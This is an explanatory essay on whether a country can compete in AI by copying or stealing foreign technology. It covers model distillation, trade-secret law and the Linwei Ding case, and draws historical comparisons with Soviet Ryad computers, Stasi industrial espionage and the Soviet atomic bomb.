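# Can a country keep up in AI by copying or stealing foreign technology?

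## What does it mean to compete in AI on copied technology?

Technological imitation is a firm's or country's use of products, designs or methods that someone else developed first. Countries have imitated one another through trade, study abroad, licences, espionage and taking apart foreign machines. In artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether a country that relies on imitation can stay near the frontier, or even pass it. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the firms that build them. Analysts usually express a follower's distance from the leader as a lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. In 2026 the leaders are American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the nearest followers are Chinese.

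How far copying can carry a follower depends first on what there is to copy, and so on how a firm builds a model.

### From chips to a finished model

A frontier model is a program that gets its abilities from training on examples, rather than from rules programmers write by hand. Training adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

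A large training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the firm needs software that makes them work as one machine. The industry calls this processing power compute. Staff also gather text, images and other data from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter the rest. In the next stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly each time it gets something wrong. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant.

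After its initial training, a model goes through two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the result. Developers also train models to write out their intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. This has brought large gains on hard problems, but each answer takes more compute.

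AI firms use most of their compute for experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Developers run these experiments to find out which algorithms still work at large scale. A follower who learns only what worked avoids many of the failed experiments, and that saving is the basic attraction of copying.

### What a follower can take, and by what right

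There is something to take at every layer of this process, and for each layer there are honest and dishonest ways of taking it.

| What the follower takes | Lawful ways to get it | Ways that break a contract or a law |
|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Read the papers, run the open code | Use a patented method without a licence |
| Secret methods | Rediscover them by experiment | Copy an employer's files, bribe staff, hack |
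| Model outputs | Pay for access and keep to the terms | Train a rival model on the answers against the terms; come back under false names after a ban |
| Weights | Download an open-weight model, one whose developer offers the weights to anyone | Break into a developer's servers, or get an insider to copy them |
| Chips | Buy the grades that export rules allow; rent processing time where the rules permit it | Smuggle chips or hide the real buyer |
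| Chip-making machines | Buy the types that export rules allow | Divert machines through a front company |
| People who know how | Hire them; send students abroad | Pay them to bring an employer's secrets along |

Hannas and Chang (2019), in *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, worked mainly from Chinese-language sources and judged that the main practices carrying AI knowledge to China are not illegal. The legal routes they list include conferences, university enrolments, joint research, company purchases and investment. They call other routes extralegal, such as talent-recruitment programmes and technology transfer centres, where no outsider examines the transactions and so nobody can tell whether they are lawful. Their survey predates commercial chatbots, so it has little bearing on the copying of model outputs, which most of the argument is now about.

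Theft has a fairly definite meaning in American law. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not generally know it. Acquiring such a secret by "improper means" is misappropriation. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage, but the statute expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering, which is studying a finished product to work out how it was made. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual* also treats taking a product apart as a legal way to discover a secret. Hannas and Chang list reverse engineering among illegal transfers, which is too sweeping as a description of US trade-secret law.

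The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is a clear case of theft. The Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, says Ding copied more than two thousand pages from Google's network, covering the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The title is now out of date because the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August 2026. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that China's government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September Ding was sentenced to just under a year. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. Even when a theft helps a firm in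 another country, prosecutors have to prove separately that it was done on behalf of that country.

Copying model outputs is harder to classify. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors, as Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes. A customer who ignores these restrictions breaks a contract. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that this is not theft, because the distiller never enters the developer's systems or obtains the weights. US copyright does not cover text without enough human authorship, and answers that anyone with an account can get are hard to describe as secret. On this view, a distiller is more likely to break the law by how they gain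 access. If a developer cuts a user off and the user returns with false accounts or somebody else's credentials, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, may apply. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaching the terms of use alone generally does not violate the Act.

Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* takes the opposite view. It argues that someone who owns a product outright is free to reverse engineer it, but a chatbot's customer holds only a conditional licence, and that using fake accounts and disguised queries already amounts to improper means. Courts have not explicitly decided the point, as Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, told the New York Times in remarks that appear in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Until one does, the practice is accurately called "unauthorised distillation",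 because whether it is theft remains contested.

Export controls restrict who may receive a chip or a machine, regardless of who owns it. A buyer who pays full price for a smuggled processor has not stolen from the manufacturer, but the sale may still be a crime.

### A product and the know-how behind it

A country can have a technology without being able to make it, and can make this year's version without being able to design next year's. *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, a 1976 Defense Science Board report, made this point bluntly to the Pentagon. The task force behind it, led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments, studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and ranked 17 ways technology passes from one country to another.

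The task force ranked three kinds of transfer highest: factories that a foreign supplier builds and hands over ready to run, licences that come with extensive teaching, and joint ventures. It ranked sales of finished products without operating and maintenance data near the bottom, along with sales brochures and trade exhibits. It found that reverse engineering rarely reveals current design and manufacturing methods. A purchased product does, however, show a follower which approach succeeded, so the follower can put its effort there. Manufacturing equipment falls somewhere between. The task force singled out "keystone" equipment, the one unusual machine that completes a production line. A country with an existing industry can use such a machine to multiply its output quickly, but does not learn from it how to design the product.

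Many of the task force's members worked for companies that sold high-technology goods, and those companies would benefit from a finding that governments could relax controls on finished products. Still, the four industry panels reached their main findings separately, and their rankings agreed closely.

AI only partly fits this scheme. A model's answers, like the performance of a purchased machine, show what it can do but only hint at how. The know-how is the recipe, which includes what data to use, what order to train in, how to score tasks and what has already failed. A model's weights have no good counterpart in jet engines, because a copied file works as well as the original, needs no factory and can be trained further. A thief would therefore get a working model and some ability to improve it, but would still need the recipe to build its successor from scratch, and chips to run the model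 or train a new one.

Ding's files were closer to know-how than to a finished product. A document from his Chinese start-up, which Mint quotes from the indictment, said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding was courting investors at the time, so the word "just" may understate the difficulty. Much technical skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not convey. This is one reason the people in the table's last row can be worth more than stolen files.

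### Catching up, staying close, overtaking

Arguments about copying often confuse three goals. A follower catches up when its lag shrinks. It stays close when its lag remains short as the leader keeps advancing. It overtakes when it is first to reach a new level of capability, where it has nobody to copy.

The 1976 task force explained why the first goal is the easiest. A leader advances only by its own efforts, while a follower also benefits from whatever spreads from the leader, so the gap tends to narrow even without deliberate help. The exception is a sudden leap based on a new concept. Few people understand the concept at first, its owner knows its value and guards it, and a follower may lack the experience to use it.

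Staying close is harder, because copying takes time and the follower must repeat it for every new model. Epoch AI gives the example of a follower that understands a rival's new method on the day of release. It would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would spend those months on the next one. Real followers also need time to work out what the method was. A country that only copies therefore cannot close the gap completely while the leader keeps advancing.

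Overtaking the leader takes more than copying. Epoch AI lists three ways for a firm with little compute to compete: inventing better methods, replicating the leader's methods, and training on the leader's outputs. It concludes that only the first offers a chance of passing the leader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher model. But catching up cheaply makes overtaking easier, because the firm has money and staff left for its own inventions and needs smaller advances to pass the leader.

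### Three answers

The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, that copying condemns a country to second place. According to a summary in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, a Soviet official ordered engineers to reproduce a smuggled American chip exactly, and this kind of policy left the Soviet Union dependent on other people's innovations. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, reportedly gave his staff a similar warning, that distilling the American model Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let them surpass it. Another press account attributes his ban on distilling outside models to fear of the White House, so the limits of copying may not have been his only reason for it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has argued that abilities gained by distillation may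 not last as methods of detecting it improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The second answer is that copying is a stage on the way to leadership. Its proponents, many of whom study East Asian development, point to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where firms began with licensed or imitated foreign technology and some went on to lead their industries. Hannas and Chang reach a similar view of China by a different argument. They say its reputation as a copycat is overstated, and describe its mix of foreign models and domestic research as competitive and effective. This answer differs from Miller's on whether the copier learns to design its own technology in the process.

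The third answer is that the question is wrongly put, because China, today's main follower, already does its own research and is held back by a lack of compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has devised methods that make models cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It guesses, on evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation makes up for only part of such a gap. At a congressional hearing reported in Quaggin's *China willing to ‘buy’ or ‘steal’ US tech to get ahead*, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, called compute the "single most important input to winning". At the same hearing, the chairman of the House committee on China quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the firm's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. If they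 are right, the supply of chips would matter more than either a ban on copying or a licence to copy.

China is the current test case for these answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, that named six Chinese AI companies and described distillation of American models as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. Chinese officials had told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique. On 16 November, Washington said it would further tighten China's access to advanced chips, Reuters reports, so the nearest follower now faces pressure on both its copying and its compute.

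## What did the Soviet Union and East Germany gain by copying?

The Soviet Union is the standard example of a country that copied computers for decades and never caught up. Soviet-bloc copying is unusually well documented. American intelligence analysts compared the date of each Soviet model with that of the original, which shows how far behind the Soviet Union was. East Germany's foreign intelligence service left a catalogue of what its technology spies sent home, which allows an estimate of how much further behind East Germany would have been without copying. That estimate is a better test of whether copying helps.

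### From Soviet designs to IBM's

Soviet engineers began with their own designs. Around 1950, a team under Sergei Lebedev built the MESM, an early electronic computer. That line of machines led to the BESM-6, which first ran in 1968. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a popular history of Soviet computing, calls the BESM-6 a machine that almost any Western laboratory would have been proud to install. It was ten times as fast as any earlier Soviet computer, and the world's fastest machines, made by the American firm Control Data, were only a little more than twice as fast as the BESM-6. But it still used separate transistors when Western makers were moving to integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, and Soviet factories built only about 350 BESM-6s in 20 years.

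The larger problem was that the Soviet Union had too few computers. By one count, it had 5,500 in working order in January 1970, compared with 24,000 in Western Europe and 62,500 in the United States. According to a *Scientific American* survey from the same year, Soviet design was as clever as any in the world, and the country lagged because of the quality of its production.

The Soviet Union also lacked a good family of compatible machines, in which a program written for one model runs on the others. Its own attempt, the Ural-10 series of the 1960s, was weak. IBM had introduced such a family in 1964 with the System/360, a range of mainframes, the large computers that served whole offices and laboratories. Customers could move to a bigger model without rewriting their software.

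The Soviet government announced its own compatible family of computers, called Ryad ("series") or the Unified System, in 1967. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined in 1969. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) dates the final decision to follow IBM to 1969, although some design groups must have started earlier, because prototypes were in testing by 1971. The Soviet Union and East Germany had each tried IBM's architecture before, in computers called the ASVT and the R-21. Both attempts failed because the available components and circuits were not good enough, so the planners who chose to copy IBM had some warning that a good design would not make up for poor parts.

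At the time, the decision looked like a success to some well-informed outsiders. In his 1979 article "Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer: An Overview", Seymour Goodman, an American specialist on Soviet computing, described considerable progress over the previous decade and "a massive transfer of foreign computer technology" (quoted in *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*). He thought the Soviet Union had learned that it could not build up computing on the scale it wanted without substantial involvement with the rest of the world.

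### What the designers took from IBM

The Ryad designers mainly copied the architecture, meaning the set of instructions and the data formats that software relies on. They built their own hardware to carry out those instructions. This let them use a design that had already succeeded commercially and an enormous stock of existing programs. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) credits the choice with saving the Soviets much of the research cost of a new computer and most of the cost of its software.

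The Soviet bloc used nearly every available way to collect information on IBM's machines. According to the CIA's 1980 study, technical documents, both published and proprietary, helped the designers more than the IBM computers they acquired. That fits the Pentagon task force's 1976 ranking.

Even so, no Ryad computer was an exact replica of an IBM model. The designers worked with different electronic components, so copying IBM's circuits in detail would have helped them little. They also seem to have used different methods for arithmetic. Compatibility suffered in some models. Hungarian engineers, for example, failed to run a System/360 program on the Soviet-designed ES-1020. East Germany's ES-1040, the best copy in the first Ryad generation, ran an unmodified IBM operating system. Yet it was partly an original design, because it combined several features for increasing speed that no single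 IBM model offered together.

The same was true of chips. The CIA found in 1985 that Soviet engineers generally adapted American microprocessors to their own manufacturing processes, though orders to copy a chip exactly, like the one in Miller's anecdote, may well have been common. (A microprocessor is a computer's central processor on a single chip or a small set of chips.) The agency estimated that a team would need one to four years to reverse engineer a microprocessor. It also found evidence that Soviet designers could create their own.

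Software was far easier to copy. According to the same report, once the Soviets had obtained a program, even a novice could start making copies of it. By the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc appeared to be using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. This is the closest Cold War parallel to copying an AI model's weights, and in both cases the copy still needs a computer to run on.

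### When the copies arrived

According to the CIA, the first Ryad machines reached users seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts, as did the second generation, which followed IBM's System/370. Those figures compare only first installation dates. After accounting for quantity, quality and performance for the money, the CIA's analysts put ordinary Soviet users about four years further back, or some 11 to 12 years behind in all.

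When IBM brought out a new generation, the Soviet bloc followed after about the same lag as before, seven to eight years, so it kept pace with IBM but didn't catch up. The System/370 was already on the market when the first Ryad models went into production.

Copied microprocessors generally arrived four to seven years after the American originals. The K1810, for instance, came six years after Intel's 8086. Minicomputers, the smaller machines used in factories and laboratories, lagged by about four to six years. Two Soviet models, the SM-3 and SM-4, resembled the American firm DEC's PDP-11 so closely that they could run DEC's software unchanged. In 1981 the Soviet state gave ten managers and engineers a prize for developing them.

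Ideas travelled much faster than products. The CIA noted in 1980 that the ES-1033, a Ryad model of the mid-1970s, linked its main parts through a shared channel only a couple of years after Western makers did so in similar computers. Soviet designers evidently read the Western literature closely and understood it. The long delays came later, in turning a working design into a machine that a customer could use.

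The bloc also made far fewer Ryad computers than the 35,000 it had hoped to have running by 1980. According to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, the partners made about 5,000 in the first five years after the machines appeared, while IBM sold roughly 35,000 of its own, and the bloc's yearly production never exceeded a third of the target. Copying still gave the bloc a great deal of new computing. The 5,000 machines were shared among several countries, but they nearly equaled the number of computers in the whole Soviet Union in 1970.

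### Low volume and bad metal

Finished chip designs took a long time to become products largely because factories had to raise their yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. A chip goes through a long series of steps, and a fault in any of them can ruin it. Engineers find the faulty steps by studying rejects. In a factory that makes millions of chips, they see the same defect repeatedly and can soon trace it to its cause, while in a factory that makes a few thousand, they may take much longer to notice a pattern. Higher yield then makes each chip cheaper, which brings more orders and more experience.

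Companies in the non-communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was two to three orders of magnitude lower, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000, though it admitted that its information was fragmentary. Even the high estimate is only about one percent of non-communist output. American manufacturers attributed a significant part of their high yields to their large volumes. The Soviets therefore needed higher volume to improve their factories, but they could not reach it without better factories, and stolen blueprints could not solve that problem.

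Soviet engineers often worked around the problem by dividing a processor among several simpler chips, each of which was easier to make. They did this even with types of circuit for which no Western firm thought the method worthwhile. The resulting processors were bulkier, more expensive and less reliable than a single chip. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) cites the director of a Soviet research institute as saying that Soviet microprocessors cost ten times as much as those made elsewhere. The Agat, a Soviet computer modelled on the Apple, was quoted at $17,000 in 1984, about ten times the price of an Apple. A 1986 report put its value at $5,000, and by then the Soviets had given up mass-producing it.

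Wellman, a US Marine writing at the National Defense University, reports estimates that put the overall computer gap in 1985 at 10 to 15 years. The gap in production was also enormous, though smaller than the three orders of magnitude he claims. He compares the roughly 38 million computers in use in the United States, a stock built up over many years, with Soviet plans to make tens of thousands a year.

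A better design or machine would not necessarily have helped, as a memory plant in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, showed. The Soviet Union bought the complete factory from a Japanese company in the mid-1970s. It made plated-wire memory, which stores each bit of data in a thin magnetic film on a wire. The sale included enough documentation for the Soviets to build duplicate plants. The 1976 task force had ranked this kind of transfer highest.

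The Japanese company handed over the plant in December 1976. Its rated output was 120 million bits a year, more than the equivalent plants in Japan. In the first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of its rated output for that period. The CIA blamed the poor quality of the Soviet metals used in the plant, not the Japanese equipment. The contract had not improved the Soviet metal industry, which the plant depended on.

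The Japanese company also stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976, the year of the handover. It cost about a dollar a bit, when most other kinds cost pennies or less. The purchase made some sense, because plated wire keeps its data without power and withstands radiation. American missiles and spacecraft used it for that reason, and the CIA expected the Soviets to use it similarly. But for making mainstream computer memory, the plant was already obsolete when it opened. A crash programme to build a single weapon, such as the Soviet atomic bomb, could absorb this kind of waste more easily than an industry that had to supply thousands of customers.

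### Did copying cause the lag?

If Miller is right that copying keeps a country in second place, the Soviet Union made a mistake by having capable designers imitate IBM. His claim must be partly true, because a copier always starts late. The CIA also noted in 1980 that the Soviet bloc had committed its future computers to IBM's architecture. It expected the lag to grow, with the bloc using machines in the late 1980s that were comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

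However, this view does not fit the timing well. Soviet computers were already scarce and badly made before Ryad, as the 1970 count shows. Products that copied less from Western models were also late. The table uses the CIA's 1985 estimates.

| Soviet product | What it drew on | Time behind the American product |
|---|---|---|
| Ryad mainframes | IBM System/360 and System/370 | 7 to 8 years |
| Microprocessors | Mostly American chips, adapted | 4 to 7 years |
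| SM minicomputers | Hewlett-Packard and DEC machines | 4 to 6 years |
| First supercomputer | Largely Soviet design | At least 9 years |

The supercomputer in the last row was the Elbrus-2, which came from Lebedev's old institute. Soviet sources mentioned it as early as 1977, but a Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that nobody had yet produced one. The CIA did not expect a Soviet supercomputer before 1985, whereas the first American one, the Cray-1, had reached customers in 1976. The Elbrus-2's predecessor, the Elbrus-1, borrowed some features resembling those of an American Burroughs machine but was far more ambitious. In theory it could combine up to ten processors, but nearly all the machines one CIA informant knew of had only one, perhaps because the operating system could not manage more. A supercomputer is harder to build than a minicomputer, so the table cannot prove that Soviet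 designers did worse on their own, but it does make it seem unlikely that they would have kept pace if the planners had left them alone.

Western firms also copied IBM, and some of them prospered. Companies such as Amdahl sold IBM-compatible mainframes that were often nearly as good as IBM's and always cheaper. As far as the CIA could tell, some of these firms followed IBM's logical designs more closely than the Ryad engineers did. Their success suggests that imitating the System/360 was not itself the handicap. These firms had good components, competent suppliers and customers who could go elsewhere. Amdahl's founder had also helped to design the System/360, which gave the company an advantage that no embargoed country could get from documents.

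Progress also varied within the bloc. Bulgaria started making a large disk drive, comparable to an IBM model, about four years before the Soviet Union announced its own. Both countries were following the same Western technology under broadly the same restrictions, so the difference must have come from how well each organised the work.

In 1985 the CIA listed several reasons for the Soviet lag, and copying was not one of them. Central planning made it hard to change a design or find a scarce part. Managers often sacrificed quality to meet quotas, and they gained little by taking a risk on something new. Design institutes and factories were separate organisations, and some designs had to be reworked because the factory could not build them. Customers received poor support and had few ways to report faults. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done, so they repeated it.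 Officials also worried that widespread computers would weaken the state's control of information.

Western export controls made matters worse, especially for chips. Through CoCom, the United States and its allies restricted what their companies could sell to the communist bloc. The United States tightened its own rules in 1979 and again under Ronald Reagan. According to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, Soviet engineers could still get plans for newer chips, but their factories lacked the equipment to make such small components. An embargo therefore gives a country more reason to copy but makes it less able to use what it copies. If we simply compared countries that copied with countries that didn't, we would wrongly attribute some of the embargo's effect to copying.

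Copying set a minimum lag, which planning, secrecy, bad materials and the embargo then lengthened. How much original work the Soviet Union lost by following IBM remains uncertain, because nobody can compare its computer industry with the one it would have had without Ryad. East Germany's spy records come closer to providing such a comparison.

### What the Stasi's reports were worth

The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had a department for science and technology. By the late 1980s the department employed 260 to 400 people, depending on the count, and drew on a network of informants in West German companies and universities, many of them mid-ranking engineers. By 1970, East German specialists had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360. In 1973 the Dresden firm Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers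 a year.

The department entered each report into a database with the date, the informant's code name and keywords. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. The economists Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate what the spying was worth to the East German economy between 1970 and 1989.

The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) matched informants' reports to industries by assigning as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as possible to 16 sectors. One report with keywords such as "microelectronics", "plasma physics" and "crystal growing" counted once for electronics and once for chemicals. The analysis covered 151,627 reports and excluded those on subjects outside the 16 sectors, such as military hygiene. Twenty informants supplied more than a fifth of everything in the database. The most prolific,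 code-named "Froebel", supplied 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989.

For each sector the economists then calculated total factor productivity in both Germanys. This is the output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology. If West German chemical plants get more from the same workers and machines than East German plants do, the difference appears as a productivity gap. The study asks whether that gap shrank more, over the next three years, in sectors where the Stasi had received more reports. In simplified form, the equation is:

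change in log gap = β × (reports ÷ output) + γ × patent gap + δ × initial log gap + sector effect + year effect

The coefficient β measures the effect of spying, and a negative value means spying narrowed the gap. Dividing by output adjusts for industry size, since a thousand reports matter more to a small industry than to a large one. The patent gap is a proxy for the difference in ordinary research. The initial gap matters because a sector that starts far behind tends to grow faster even without spying. Sector effects remove permanent differences between industries, and year effects remove shocks that hit every industry at once.

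In the published article, an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of reports narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points. In a separate calculation for output per worker, about four-fifths of the narrowing came from faster growth in East Germany and the rest from slower growth in the West, as one would expect if East German factories were using the information.

### Could something else explain the result?

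The Stasi chose where to send its spies, and it may have picked industries that East Germany already planned to modernise, in which case they would have improved even without the stolen documents. Glitz and Meyersson tried to avoid this problem by using two sources of variation in the reports that, they argue, were unrelated to an industry's prospects.

One is the position of informants who were already active in 1970. If a quarter of their reports that year concerned chemicals, the method assigns to chemicals a quarter of all the reports they sent in a later year, whatever they actually wrote about. The predicted flow is therefore divided according to where the informants were at the start, and the Stasi's later changes of priority cannot affect that division.

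The other method uses the loss of productive informants. If someone who had been sending at least 20 reports a year on an industry suddenly stopped, and that industry's gap then widened relative to the others, the information had probably been useful. Both methods produced larger estimates of the benefit than the simple comparison did.

In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson also checked whether Stasi reports were correlated with changes in the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed countries. They found no correlation, as expected, because those countries never saw the reports. This makes it less likely that the Stasi simply concentrated on industries where West Germany was about to slow down.

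The statistical support is weaker than the headline result suggests. Because the data cover only sixteen sectors, Glitz and Meyersson used a resampling method suited to small numbers of groups. For the simple comparison, it gives p-values between about 0.01 and 0.07, depending on how they measured productivity. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if spying had no effect. For the two methods meant to establish causation, the p-values mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. When the economists measured changes over one year instead of three, the estimate based on vanished informants switched sign, though that method has little statistical power over one year.

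The effect of spying is especially hard to isolate in electronics. In the 1970s East Germany's leaders decided to make the country a world leader in computers, and they invested in chip production at the same time as they spied on Western electronics firms. When the economists leave out the computer and electronics sector, the simple estimate falls by about a fifth for one-year changes and by about three-quarters for five-year changes. The evidence makes it likely that spying raised productivity, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

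### Running to stay in place

In the main published result, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage. For example, if East German productivity was 40 percent of the West German level, it would have been a little under 35 percent without espionage. The American Economic Association expresses the same result as a gain, saying that spying kept East German productivity about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been and that the total return was roughly 10 billion euros a year.

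That is a very large return for a department of a few hundred people. The Stasi's own estimate was much lower. According to the historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson cite, it estimated that its spying had saved industry about 75 million marks in research spending. The two figures measure different things, since a stolen process can raise output by much more than it would have cost to invent, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely too heavily on the larger one.

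A small number of high-quality reports produced most of the benefit, so a security service could block most leaks and still lose most of the value. The gains were also larger in sectors where East German technology was already closer to West Germany's. A likely reason is that engineers who already understood most of a process could see what a stolen document added to it. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity.

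None of this brought East Germany level with the West, even in electronics, which received far more intelligence reports relative to its output than any other sector. Judging by the averages in Glitz and Meyersson's data, West German electronics workers each produced about seven times as much as East German ones over the whole period. Output per worker rose by about 12 percent every three years on both sides, so the gap hardly moved. Part of the East's growth came from investment in more equipment. Total factor productivity, which excludes the effect of that investment, rose by about 8 percent every three years in the West and by less than 5 percent in the East. Spying probably helped East Germany's electronics industry fall behind more slowly than it otherwise would have.

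Spying also seems to have displaced some of the country's own research. The published article reports that it "tended to crowd out" open research and development, which the economists measure by patents. That measure probably exaggerates the effect, because an engineer who reproduces a stolen invention has nothing new to patent, and patents would fall even if laboratories stayed just as busy. Still, a laboratory that spends its time reproducing IBM's inventions has less time for its own. In remarks carried by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, Erik Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

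Macrakis judges the whole effort a failure. She argues that the secrecy spying required conflicted with the openness good science needs, and that East Germany's own innovation suffered as more resources went into theft. Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, also doubts the Stasi's economic value. Using the case of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of its most capable agents, he argues that the service separated observing from understanding what it had observed. Glitz and Meyersson reply that the programme looks like a success once one counts all the information that reached East Germany. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Spying may have made East German factories more productive than they would otherwise have been and still have failed to create the world-class computer industry the leadership wanted.

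East Germany also had few other ways to get Western technology. The embargo restricted what it could buy, and it had little of the foreign investment and migration that spread know-how between most industrial countries. A country that can read the leading country's papers, buy many of its products and send students to its universities may gain less from each stolen document, because it already has much of the information. But it may also be better able to use what it steals.

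### The one-megabit chip

The clearest test of East Germany's ambitions was a one-megabit memory chip, which could hold about a million bits. Macrakis describes a long run of earlier successes, including copying the IBM 360 and the "reinvention" of the plastic polyurethane. But she told a reporter, in an article carried by OODA Loop, that industrial espionage stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s as the country turned to advanced computing and tried to make this chip.

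Memory chips were a difficult choice for a country in East Germany's position. Each new generation packs more storage into smaller features, so it needs better manufacturing equipment, which the embargo blocked. Memory is also a mass product, so low production volume was as much of a handicap as it had been for Soviet microprocessors.

East Germany presented its first samples of the chip in 1988. According to the CIA's report on Soviet computers, American and Japanese companies had made prototypes by late 1984 and were already manufacturing memory chips with a quarter of the capacity. East Germany was therefore about four years behind at the sample stage, roughly as far behind as the quickest Soviet copies of American microprocessors had been.

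## When has copying led to independence?

The Soviet Union quickly copied the West's atomic bomb and then designed its successors without a foreign model. The Ryad computers came from the same planned economy and were developed under the same secrecy, so planning and secrecy cannot fully explain why the computers stayed seven to eight years behind. Outside the Soviet bloc, the South Korean company Samsung went from making licensed memory chips to leading the world market in about ten years, and Chinese factories went from assembling foreign high-speed trains to designing their own. Independence here means being able to design the next version of a product, even if some parts and machines come from abroad, as Samsung's did.

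### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear chain reactions before any spy reported on the subject. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published papers on them in 1939 and 1940, and in 1941 they calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of nuclear material. They built on an article that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly and also used as the basis for a secret memorandum that led to Britain's bomb project. The German invasion in June 1941 largely stopped the Soviet work, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

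In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, later the project's scientific director, saw the report about a year later and judged that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. The most detailed help came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He described the plutonium bomb and its implosion method, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates. He also reported that plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, a problem that rules out simpler designs. Soviet scientists could not yet have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to test.

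Even with documents from spies, the Soviet bomb project still needed uranium and factories. In early 1945 it employed perhaps 1,000 people. Stalin made it the country's first priority only after Hiroshima, and even then nobody knew where the uranium would come from. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. About half were mining or prospecting for uranium, mainly in East Germany, and another 200,000 were building plants. Spying aside, the project also benefited from 100 tons of uranium oxide that a Soviet team found hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

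The Soviet physicists Kurchatov and Khariton chose to copy the American plutonium bomb design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Even so, they missed their target date of 1947. They had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year, and they got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

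Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, gives a best estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union two or three years, since it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. By this estimate, spying cut the work from six or seven years to four, counting from August 1945. The estimate is a historian's judgement, but it fits with the Soviet Union's test of a bomb of its own design in September 1951. By then, however, its designers had also learned from building their copy of the American bomb.

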